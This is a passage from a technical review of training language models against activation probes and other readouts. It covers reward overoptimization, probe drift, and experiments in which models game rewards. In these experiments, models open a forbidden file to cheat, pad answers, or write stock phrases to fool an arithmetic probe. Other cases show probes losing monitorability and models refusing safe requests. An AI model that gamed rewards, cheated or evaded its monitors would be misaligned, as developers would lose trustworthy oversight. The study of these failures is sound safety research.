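The size of the penalty explains much of the difference between the two versions. A successful cheat one standard deviation above the average starts with 3.5 points. Subtraction reduces this to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 an honest failure gets, while multiplication reduces it to about −1.6. With α = 1, multiplication would reduce it only to 0.94, which is also more than an honest failure gets, and Phi-4-mini cheated 84% of the time at that setting.

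The method penalizes only answers whose shortcut scores are above their group's average, which may account for some of the remaining cheating. If every answer in a group cheats, those with the lowest scores keep all 3.5 points. This favours cheats that the probe detects poorly.

When Wu and Tang protected the tests during training, so that cheating brought no reward, the multiplied penalty hardly changed either model's cheating or its ability to solve problems. That fits the argument about pull, but they did not vary the difficulty of the problems while the penalty applied. They also found that shortcut directions extracted before and after training were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. But the trained models in that comparison had not been penalized, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would move the direction. A weak pull also doesn't guarantee safety, since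 correlates can mislead a policy that has no other reward, as happened with a probe rewarded for correct arithmetic.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's errors affect quality as optimization continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called its score the gold reward. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimized GPT-3 models against these proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward followed

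best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty weight. Both curves rise and then fall. The curve for best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

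One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model gave the experiment a consistent standard, but it evidently didn't score answers to riddles very accurately.

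Independent, normally distributed errors alone wouldn't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to features that correlate with quality in the proxy's training data but not outside it. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the labelled examples, the proxy would keep rewarding length even after answers became too long.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it through overoptimization. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimized, because a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward.

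Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. Much like stopping early, it made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. It also raised the proxy score at that point, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in quality in other settings. Rafailov and colleagues found it when training without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. In runs that allowed a large divergence, quality peaked after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fall itself.

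Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model k times. If the constants stay the same, the final gold reward rises by βd ln k, so the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. This fits the diminishing returns that Wolf and colleagues later observed over four rounds, though in a different setup.

Results on the KL penalty are more mixed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned training with the penalty stayed stable, while an objective that rewards varied outputs and ignores the starting model was fragile. At similar KL values, one size of Pythia model had badly overoptimized and two others had not yet collapsed. So a penalty that only acts like early stopping can still be useful, but no single KL value is safe for every model.

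Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions, so it preserves the starting model's mix of honest and cheating answers among those that earn the reward. Training without a penalty can sometimes improve that mix. In one case reported in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularization worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments. Gradient regularization aims to keep the policy where the scores it receives are accurate, whereas a KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves.

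Gao and colleagues' experiments did not test a linear probe on a large network, which combines good features with few fitted weights. Larger proxy reward models were overoptimized less in these experiments, which seems to count against small readouts, but each proxy was a whole pretrained language model, so the larger ones also had better features to start from. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal accuracy on held-out labels are overoptimized about equally, whatever their size. They also found that proxies of every size learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

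Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits useful optimization. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons between responses and allow a divergence of K nats, the true reward can improve by at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

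where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy. With p = 1, the useful divergence is about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and 13 nats for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as many labels therefore raises the limit on improvement by only about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best gold reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fit almost as well. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

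The limit may also be too strict for concept probes. In the model behind it, a label on one response gives no information about responses that nobody compared, but a probe generalizes to every text with similar activations. A few hundred labels could therefore support more optimization than the formula allows, provided the probe tracks the concept. If it tracks ornate prose instead, the error will generalize just as widely.

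## Experiments with fixed and moving readers

In experiments since 2025, fixed and moving readers have both had successes and failures, even though a fixed reader seems safer because it can't drift during training.

### Probes on a frozen model

Prasad and colleagues successfully trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims with a fixed reader. Their system asks the model for long factual answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. One probe finds each checkable claim in the answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false. If the claim is probably false, the policy receives it in a separate prompt, chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short reply. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the reply, and the reward is their score multiplied by the legibility and relevance ratings mentioned earlier.

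Good retractions are easier to learn than good corrections, so the policy might have ended up retracting everything. To prevent this, the researchers added a term that pushed the policy toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

After 360 training steps, the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting the replies into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from replies that fixed or withdrew a false claim. The original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims when given the same probes and inserted replies without reinforcement learning, so training accounts for at most about half of the reduction.

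The 10 points are a side effect, because the reward scored the replies and not the original answers. The share of replies that corrected or retracted a false claim rose during training, mostly in the first 300 steps. At the end, the replies still failed to correct or retract 42% of the false claims that the probes caught.

The researchers looked for simple exploits, such as avoiding false claims by making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, and the original made 63.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had supplied the labels for the probes, compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of them.

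They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They had the policy write 32 replies to each false claim and selected the best one by probe score, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, so the probes ranked the replies about equally well on both models. This result comes from a single training run, and picking the best of 32 mainly tests the top of the ranking.

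A larger weakness is that Gemini also judged the final results. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes may have learned the same error, and the evaluation would not reveal it. The researchers checked many of its judgments by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probes, and that this could change with more optimization. The concept may have been the easier feature to raise here, unlike in the earlier example with ornate prose.

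### A probe for correct arithmetic

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student report from a Stanford course, describes a failure with a moving reader. Yeung and Ramaswamy used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and the arithmetic game Countdown. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must reach the target using each number exactly once. A short program can check any answer, so this experiment has an exact verifier.

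They first trained the model for 100 steps with the verifier as the reward, which raised the model's accuracy from about 29% to 54% on a small test set. They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether an answer would be correct, using the activations at the marker where the model finishes its reasoning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it scored a random correct output above a random incorrect one 98% of the time (chance is 50%). Using the probe to pick the best of 16 outputs raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

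Finally, they replaced the verifier with the probe's score and trained for 100 steps. One run started from the model trained with the verifier, and another from the weaker model that preceded it.

| Step | First run: probe score | First run: accuracy | Second run: probe score | Second run: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
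| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, accuracy held up for about 20 steps and then fell as the score kept rising. In the second, it fell from the start.

Stock phrases explain much of the second run's score. Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for seven kinds of phrase in each output, such as "let me", "step by step" and "therefore". In the model trained with the verifier, 15% of outputs contained at least three kinds, and outputs with more kinds were more often correct (correlation 0.32). After the second run, all 8,000 outputs they checked contained at least three kinds, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. The probe had learned from examples in which tidy reasoning tended to accompany correct answers, and the policy kept the tidy reasoning without the correct arithmetic. The first run reached the same score by writing many answers to each problem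 instead.

The probe's position probably made this worse. The probe reads the activations before the model writes its answer, and a language model computes each activation only from the text up to that point. A correct equation and a wrong one therefore earn the same reward if the same reasoning comes before them. Prasad and colleagues' probes, by contrast, read the reply that they scored.

### How the arithmetic reader moved

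Yeung and Ramaswamy gave the policy only the probe's score, so training used the score-function gradient and omitted the pathwise term, although they describe their reward as giving the policy "gradient access" to the probe. The probe's weights never changed, but it read a frozen reference model that the program reloaded each round from the policy's latest checkpoint. The reader was therefore fixed within a round and moved between rounds.

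Yeung and Ramaswamy don't say how many updates a round lasted. If it was one, the reader was almost identical to the current policy, but if it was 50, the reader was fixed for half the run. They also don't report scoring the same texts with successive readers, which would have measured drift directly. The stock phrases are clear evidence of an output exploit, but drift could also have contributed to the rise in the score.

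The KL divergence they recorded leaves this possibility open. With a fixed reader, raising the average of a score between 0 and 1 from 0.452 to 0.991 requires a divergence of at least

0.991 ln(0.991/0.452) + 0.009 ln(0.009/0.548) ≈ 0.74 nats

whatever the policy writes. The first run recorded 0.37. Drift could account for the shortfall, but so could averaging the divergence over tokens, or measuring it from a reference model that the program had reloaded along the way.

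Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that training gave the probe's direction a causal role in the model. To test this, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning, let the model continue, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy after adding a random direction. Before the probe was used as the reward, the differences in accuracy at three strengths were −0.072, +0.021 and −0.031. After the first run, they were +0.041, +0.083 and −0.052.

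The +0.083 difference may well be noise. The test used about 97 partly written outputs, so the difference is about eight outputs, and its standard error is about 0.06 if the model continued each one once. Most of the difference came from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 0.237 to 0.170, while the probe's direction raised it only to 0.253. Accuracy with nothing added also varied between tests of the same trained model, from 0.237 in this test to 0.278 in another, a gap half as large as the +0.083.

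### A model's own confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, report one result of each kind, a fixed reader that failed and a moving reader that worked. Their readout needs no labels. They reward a model for self-certainty, a measure of how confidently it predicts each token of its own output. If pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for token i, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and n is the length of the output, then

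self-certainty = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a value of 0, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 1.6. Developers care about correctness and hope that models are more confident when they are right.

This worked surprisingly well when the current policy was the reader. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving it the answers. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard test of harder problems and from 67.3% to 79.2% on a set of easier word problems. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 63.6% and 82.6% on the same tests.

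The next experiment compared a fixed reader with a moving one. The fixed reader was the original model, which computed the self-certainty of each output in one run. The moving reader was the current policy, which did so in the other. With the fixed reader, the policy learned around the 100th update to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average certainty. The outputs became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. With the moving reader, training remained stable.

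Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward changing along with the policy, but they don't test how this helps. The moving reader may help by reducing the reward gained from padding. Suppose the original model has an average certainty of 10 on a solution and 20 on padding of the same length. Adding the padding raises the average from 10 to 15. If the reader is the policy itself, and training has raised its certainty on its own solutions to 18, the same padding raises the average only from 18 to 19. Other differences between outputs would then have more influence on which ones training reinforces.

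Moving readers also failed in some of Zhao and colleagues' other experiments. With the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, much like the behaviour that exploited the fixed reader, and this got worse with training. The researchers stopped this behaviour with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem. When they replaced self-certainty with a reward for low entropy, another measure of confidence, a smaller model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt.

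Another experiment put self-certainty in the loss, so that training differentiated through it. Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed. The moving reader therefore worked when its score was a scalar reward, but not when the policy was trained directly on the gradient of the score.

### Why the four results differ

The table shows the four results according to the kind of reader and whether its score remained a good guide to the concept.

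| | Score kept its link to the concept | Score lost its link to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reader | Prasad and colleagues: 12-billion-parameter model, correcting false claims, 360 steps | Zhao and colleagues: confidence of the original model, mathematics, exploited near step 100 |
| Moving reader | Zhao and colleagues: confidence of the current policy, mathematics, stable | Yeung and Ramaswamy: half-billion-parameter model, probe for correct arithmetic, 100 steps |

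Every cell of the table has an entry, so whether the reader is fixed or moving doesn't determine the outcome by itself. We can learn little about readers by comparing the success of Prasad and colleagues with the failure of Yeung and Ramaswamy, because their experiments differed in many other ways.

One difference is model size. A model with 12 billion parameters may already be able to correct many of its mistakes, whereas one with half a billion may learn stock phrases much more easily than arithmetic. The first arithmetic run also started from a model trained with the verifier, which may already have made the easy gains in accuracy. That can't explain the second run, which started from a model that was right about 30% of the time. Training with the verifier for 100 steps had raised that same model's accuracy well above 50%, but training with the probe didn't produce that improvement.

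The added judges probably matter less for this comparison than they first seem to. Judges rating legibility and relevance would catch gibberish, and might catch an unrelated problem at the end of an answer. But a tidy paragraph of reasoning that ends with a wrong sum is legible and on topic, so a judge would have had to check the arithmetic to stop that exploit.

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried this by multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however highly the probe scored it. Accuracy did not collapse over 100 steps, and the model's first answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the verifier alone. They don't consider that gain reliable. The method needs a verifier, and a developer who has one has less reason to use a probe.

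The length of training doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way either. Prasad and colleagues trained for the most steps and saw no collapse, but steps vary in size. Zhao and colleagues used 224 outputs per update when comparing readers and 896 in their main runs, so the exploit at update 100 of the comparison appeared after as many outputs as 25 updates of a main run. Learning rates and KL penalties also differed between the experiments.

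Only the two results from Zhao and colleagues compare fixed and moving readers on the same task with the same score, and they favour the moving reader. It isn't clear that this would carry over to probes. Self-certainty computed by the current policy measures that policy's certainty by definition, even after its weights change. A probe is fitted to the activations of an earlier model, so it may no longer measure the same concept once the policy has changed.

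### Both kinds of reader with probes

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison for probes in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They tested three ways of using a probe's score as a penalty. In the first, the reader was the current policy and the program treated the score as a constant. In the second, the reader was also the current policy, but the program differentiated through the score, which adds the pathwise term. In the third, the reader was a separate frozen model.

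The first task was a version of Countdown in which Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, worked with files. One file contained the numbers, and another, which the model was instructed not to open, contained the target. The prompt gave an interval whose lowest number was always the target. The model could therefore earn full reward honestly by learning this rule, or dishonestly by opening the forbidden file.

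Without a penalty, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With any of the three penalties, cheating almost disappeared within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96% to 98% of problems honestly. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect, so the reduction in cheating depended on the content of the readout.

The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles, along with a file that contained the best move but that they were forbidden to open. The original model had opened this file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. The penalized models opened it in at most 0.4% of attempts, although they had never trained on chess. The share of puzzles solved honestly rose to between 48% and 60% with the policy as the reader, and to 71% with the frozen reader. But the frozen reader was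 a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own direction, so the higher figure may be due to its size.

This task was favourable to the probes because a separate reward for correct solutions stayed in place throughout and the honest rule was easy to learn once cheating no longer increased the reward.

In the second task, the readout supplied the whole reward, apart from a KL penalty. Fel and colleagues trained two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. They based the reward on a direction, the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe answers. The fixed reader was a frozen copy of the starting model. The moving reader was the current policy, and they recalculated the direction after every update. They compared both readers with a probe that they refitted after every update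 and differentiated through.

The table gives the results for Mistral. Another model rated the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well a probe fitted before training still separated harmful from safe answers.

| Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Fixed reader, score as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
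| Moving reader, score as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Moving reader, gradient through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |

On these measures, the fixed and moving readers gave the same results when the score was a scalar reward. Whether the program differentiated through the score made a much larger difference. Each setting had only one run, but the results for Llama were similar.

The models became less harmful but also refused more safe requests. The researchers selected the least harmful version of each model that still answered at least 80% of the safe requests and kept 95% of its general ability. For Mistral, both kinds of reward produced a selected version at the 80% limit.

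Longer training with the fixed reader turned the answers into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the readout scored as harmless. A repeated refusal really is harmless, so this is not quite an output exploit. The readout measured harmlessness correctly, but harmlessness was only part of what the developers wanted. Prasad and colleagues avoided a similar problem by also rewarding relevance.

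### Toxicity and a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes in two kinds of training that are not quite reinforcement learning. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. Before this training, the model gave toxic responses to about 23 of 100 test comments.

In the first method, the untrained model wrote five responses to each comment, and a probe on its activations marked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. Training then made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. All the scoring happened before training, so the reader was fixed and no gradient passed through the probe. The share of toxic responses fell to 14%, compared with 11% when a separate text classifier chose the pairs.

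In the second method, the researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty. They wanted the model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The gradient passed through the probe to the model's activations. Training without the penalty raised the share of toxic responses to 38%, and adding the penalty reduced this only to 35%.

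This looks like another case where scalar scores worked better than differentiating through a probe, but the two methods also differed in their data and aims. Each experiment used one run, and the gap between 38% and 35% is three responses. The text classifier also supplied the probes' labels and judged the final responses, so its advantage in the first method is unsurprising. Neither method had an independent verifier.

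Wehner and Fritz also found that probes they had kept out of training worked better on the model trained with probe-chosen pairs (AUROC 0.94) than on the one trained with classifier-chosen pairs (0.87). They suggest that preferring responses by probe score encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. They collected the activations while each trained model wrote its own responses, so differences in the responses could also have changed the AUROC.

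### How much readouts drift

Fel and colleagues measured drift on its own by running the same labelled texts through their models before and after training. The table gives the results for the original probes. The first two rows show balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), and the last two show AUROC. For both measures, 0.5 is chance.

| Task and length of training | How the score entered training | Before | After |
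|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, 150 updates | As a scalar penalty on the reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Forbidden file, 150 updates | With a gradient through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Harmful answers, 50 updates | As a scalar reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, 50 updates | With a gradient through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 |

These results are consistent with the two-term gradient, since drift was much larger when training included the pathwise term. A further test isolated that term by taking a method that scored the policy's text with a fixed reader and adding a loss that differentiated through a probe on the policy's own activations. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.82 without the added loss and 0.67 with it. The corresponding figures for Llama were 0.84 and 0.74.

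After 400 updates with the gradient passing through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, meaning it tended to score harmful answers as safer than safe ones. A new linear probe fitted to the same model still had an AUROC of at least 0.83. On the forbidden-file task, new probes recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. A linear probe could therefore still read the information, but not along the old probe's direction.

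Scalar reward can change a policy's internal representations as well as its outputs, but a probe can still work after such a change. In one run with the fixed reader, the direction separating harmful from safe answers turned by about 50 degrees on Mistral, but the original probe's AUROC remained at 0.84. Suppose, for example, that harmful and safe answers initially differ by (1, 0) in two activations, and a probe reads only the first. If training changes the difference to (1, 1.2), the direction turns by 50 degrees, but the answers still differ by 1 in the activation that the probe reads.

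A probe can also keep ranking examples well after its cutoff stops working. In the logic-puzzle experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov, where the probe played no part in the reward, a positive score meant that the goal was derivable. After ten models had collapsed into answering "derivable" too often, their average probe scores were between +22 and +27 on derivable puzzles and between +2 and +13 on the others. With the original cutoff of zero, the probe would label most puzzles derivable. Yet its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so a higher cutoff would separate the two kinds well. A shift shared by all the scores would cancel out in comparisons within a group, but it would mislead a developer who uses the original cutoff to raise an alarm.

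Other training without a probe in the reward gives similar baselines. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted one probe before the verifier training and another after it. On the trained model, the old probe had an AUROC of 0.953 and the new one 0.982. In a preliminary test, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the AUROC of a safety probe changed by at most 0.002 after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the activations of those models had barely changed, and according to the paper, such models can't show whether a probe survives a larger change. So some drift is normal, and a small drop in AUROC after training on a probe's score isn't necessarily a sign of evasion.

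*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) reports the most complete separation of probe score and behaviour. It trains models to give fewer harmful answers by differentiating through probes on the policy's own activations. In the setting it calls frozen, the probes' weights stay fixed but the network they read keeps changing, so the reader moves. The probe loss fell to zero, meaning that every activation was well inside the region the probes classified as safe, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

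When Libon and colleagues instead refitted the probes after every update, harmfulness fell substantially. Each refit found the current direction of harmfulness, so moving the activations past an old probe kept the loss low only briefly. New probes fitted at the end had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models.

Refitting the training probe helped to change the behaviour, but in Fel and colleagues' version of this training, the original probe deteriorated with or without refitting. A developer who trains this way needs new labels or a trusted set of old ones to check the model afterward. With a scalar reward, the original probe remained usable in most of these runs, though it still could not be used to tell whether a harmless answer was also good.

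## Agents that search over plans scored by a readout

A trained policy writes a description by sampling words from probabilities that earlier updates have shaped. It doesn't search for the highest-scoring description, and it would write the same text if the developers had since deleted the probe. The same weights also produce its answers to every other prompt, so training can't tailor each answer to the readout as activation maximization tailors each picture. By contrast, an AI that imagines several plans and uses a readout to choose among them searches for a high score every time it makes a decision.

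### What reward leaves behind

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues for seeing policies as habits. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led to it. While the robot is tidying, its network is probably representing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". If the robot later learns what the button does, that knowledge does not by itself give it a reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

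Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, and argues that reinforcement learning will not produce one by default. Although textbooks often say that reinforcement learning agents maximize reward, the proofs that some algorithms reach the best possible policy assume that the algorithm takes every option into account. Such an algorithm would eventually send the agent to fetch a drug from the other side of the world if the drug were rewarding enough. People mostly avoid this because they never try every option.

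In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the world for planning. These methods include GRPO and the other score-function methods described earlier.

Turner argues that developers can keep the systems that earn high reward without ending up with systems that aim at reward. Evolution, for example, selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selection also can't distinguish seeking reward from seeking whatever accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red things.

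This answers the concern about motives well but offers little reassurance about outputs. When moss outscores oaks, as in the earlier example, selecting for score means selecting for moss, and a policy can score well merely by having a habit of writing about moss. Turner made a similar distinction in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, between pursuing the reward signal for its own sake and finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) divides the unintended behaviour further, into habits that a flawed reward has reinforced and cheating on a task as the prompt states it. The moss habit is the first kind, and it can form even if the policy has no representation of the probe.

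*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) applies the selection argument to the people who design the algorithms. It points out that these researchers pursue high reward, and predicts that a heavily refined method such as Dreamer will produce policies that look more like reward maximizers. Turner replied that the selection people apply is probably too weak to make policies care about reward. With a readout, this selection could still do harm without changing what any policy cares about. For example, a developer who trains 20 policies and releases the one with the highest probe score has added another search for output exploits.

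A network can also learn a search procedure as a habit, so model-free training can produce a system that pursues reward. One critic of Turner's essay describes a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and if the levers are swapped, it keeps pulling left until further training changes its weights. A network that receives a record of its recent rewards can learn to adapt from the same training. After a swap, it fails perhaps five times and then changes levers, even though its weights are frozen.

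In the 2025 post, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner also cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is limited evidence, because a model that leaves its reward function alone might still choose its answers for the reward, and Turner acknowledges that researchers can't yet reliably test for this. A commenter adds that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tries strange new approaches that training never rewarded, as long as they fit its idea of solving the task. To that extent, o3 chooses by an internal standard, as a planner does.

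### A high value for one concept

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, describes an agent with a world model that learns by predicting what it will sense next and a separate value function that scores the agent's thoughts. He gives the example of a person who hears someone they idolize rave about the moon and becomes a moon enthusiast. The person's beliefs about the moon need not change, but every thought that involves the moon becomes more appealing, including thoughts of moon posters and of travelling there.

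In 2023 Byrnes suggested that developers let an AI's world model learn from human language until it had a concept of human flourishing, then find the activations for that concept and give them a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero and let useful steps, such as recharging a battery, regain some value by serving the main goal. Byrnes called the plan mediocre and did not know whether it would lead to a good future.

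As a simplification, Byrnes treats value as linear. If h is the list of activations that make up a thought, its value is

V(h) = w·h

This is the formula for a linear probe, apart from a constant. The world model corresponds to the reader and the value corresponds to the readout, but the agent uses the readout to choose what to do instead of receiving it as a reward for text it has already written.

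The developers also face the labelling problem that affects probes. If they look for activations that occur when people in videos say "human flourishing", they may find the concept of someone saying those words rather than the concept of human flourishing. Byrnes accepts this risk and proposes checking when the activations occur and what they connect to.

### One decision, step by step

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* describes how Byrnes thinks the human brain makes decisions, and a brain-like AI would work similarly. Suppose developers have given "tree" a high value, and the agent must decide what to do with a bare plot of land.

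1. The world model settles on one thought, such as "plant oaks on the plot". The thought has to fit what the agent senses and knows, so it can't be "the plot is already a wood".
2. Many small predictors read the thought's activations. Each forecasts one signal, such as a sweet taste in a person. One of them guesses the thought's overall value, here 0.6.
3. A built-in part of the system combines these forecasts with direct information, such as pain or hunger in a person or a low battery in a machine. It accepts the guess or overrides it.
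4. Since the final value is positive, the thought persists. It can start actions and call up further thoughts, such as ordering saplings. A negative value would have made the agent drop the thought and, as Byrnes's introduction to the *Valence series* puts it, go "fishing (partly randomly)" for a new one.
5. Another thought may occur to the agent, such as "cover the plot with moss and green paint". If it scores 0.9, it displaces the oaks. If it had scored less, the oaks would have come back.
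6. The agent learns from what follows. Prediction errors correct the world model, the predictors learn to forecast their signals better, and the agent becomes more likely to produce thoughts of high value.

Byrnes argues that thoughts have to take turns because each one involves patterns across much of the same network. The process may have evolved from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line and turns at random, more often when conditions are getting worse. This search needs only a signal of whether conditions are improving, not a gradient.

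### Why the loop does not close

Many people expect a network trained on a readout of its own activations to learn to defeat the readout. Byrnes agreed about language models, but argued in 2026 that a brain-like agent avoids the most direct form of the problem. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward apparently depends on what its world model represents. Yet this reward doesn't quickly teach people to believe that all their friends are happy.

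Byrnes's explanation is that beliefs and desires learn separately. Write φ for the weights of the world model and ω for the weights of the value function. A readout s of the agent's beliefs depends on φ and helps to set the reward. The reward changes only ω, and prediction errors change φ. For any given thought, then,

∂s/∂ω = 0

A reward update can change how much the agent likes a thought, but not how the readout scores it, because the update changes no weight that the readout depends on. In Byrnes's words, "The loop doesn't close." Leaving out the pathwise term would not be enough to ensure this. In the earlier example, one weight controlled both the choice of text and the scale of the score, so scalar reward moved the scale as a side effect.

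Drift can still happen indirectly, and *Valence & Beliefs* (Byrnes, 2023) describes some of the ways. People can't make themselves believe that an empty wallet is full, because they can see that it isn't, but they can choose what to look at. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the top 50, and ordinary prediction learning will then strengthen the belief. An agent that values trees highly could similarly fill its experience with material that stretches its concept of a tree.

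Byrnes also argues that the brain treats value as a kind of sense data when it groups things into concepts. A person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may come to feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. If an AI's world model does this too, raising the value of "tree" could change which things the agent counts as trees. A concept can also split as the agent learns more, which could leave the value attached to something the developers didn't intend.

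In current language models, one set of weights holds both what the model knows and what it tends to do. A commenter on the 2026 argument suggested applying reward updates only to the weights responsible for desires. It is unclear whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making it less capable.

Byrnes corrected the argument in February 2026 by adding the case mentioned earlier, in which the agent is rewarded for a plan to deceive that the probe happens to miss. A plan that only partly avoids the probe may also earn some reward, and the agent could then improve on it step by step. Separating beliefs from desires therefore protects against readout drift but still allows a version of output exploits in which the agent exploits the readout through its plans instead of its outputs.

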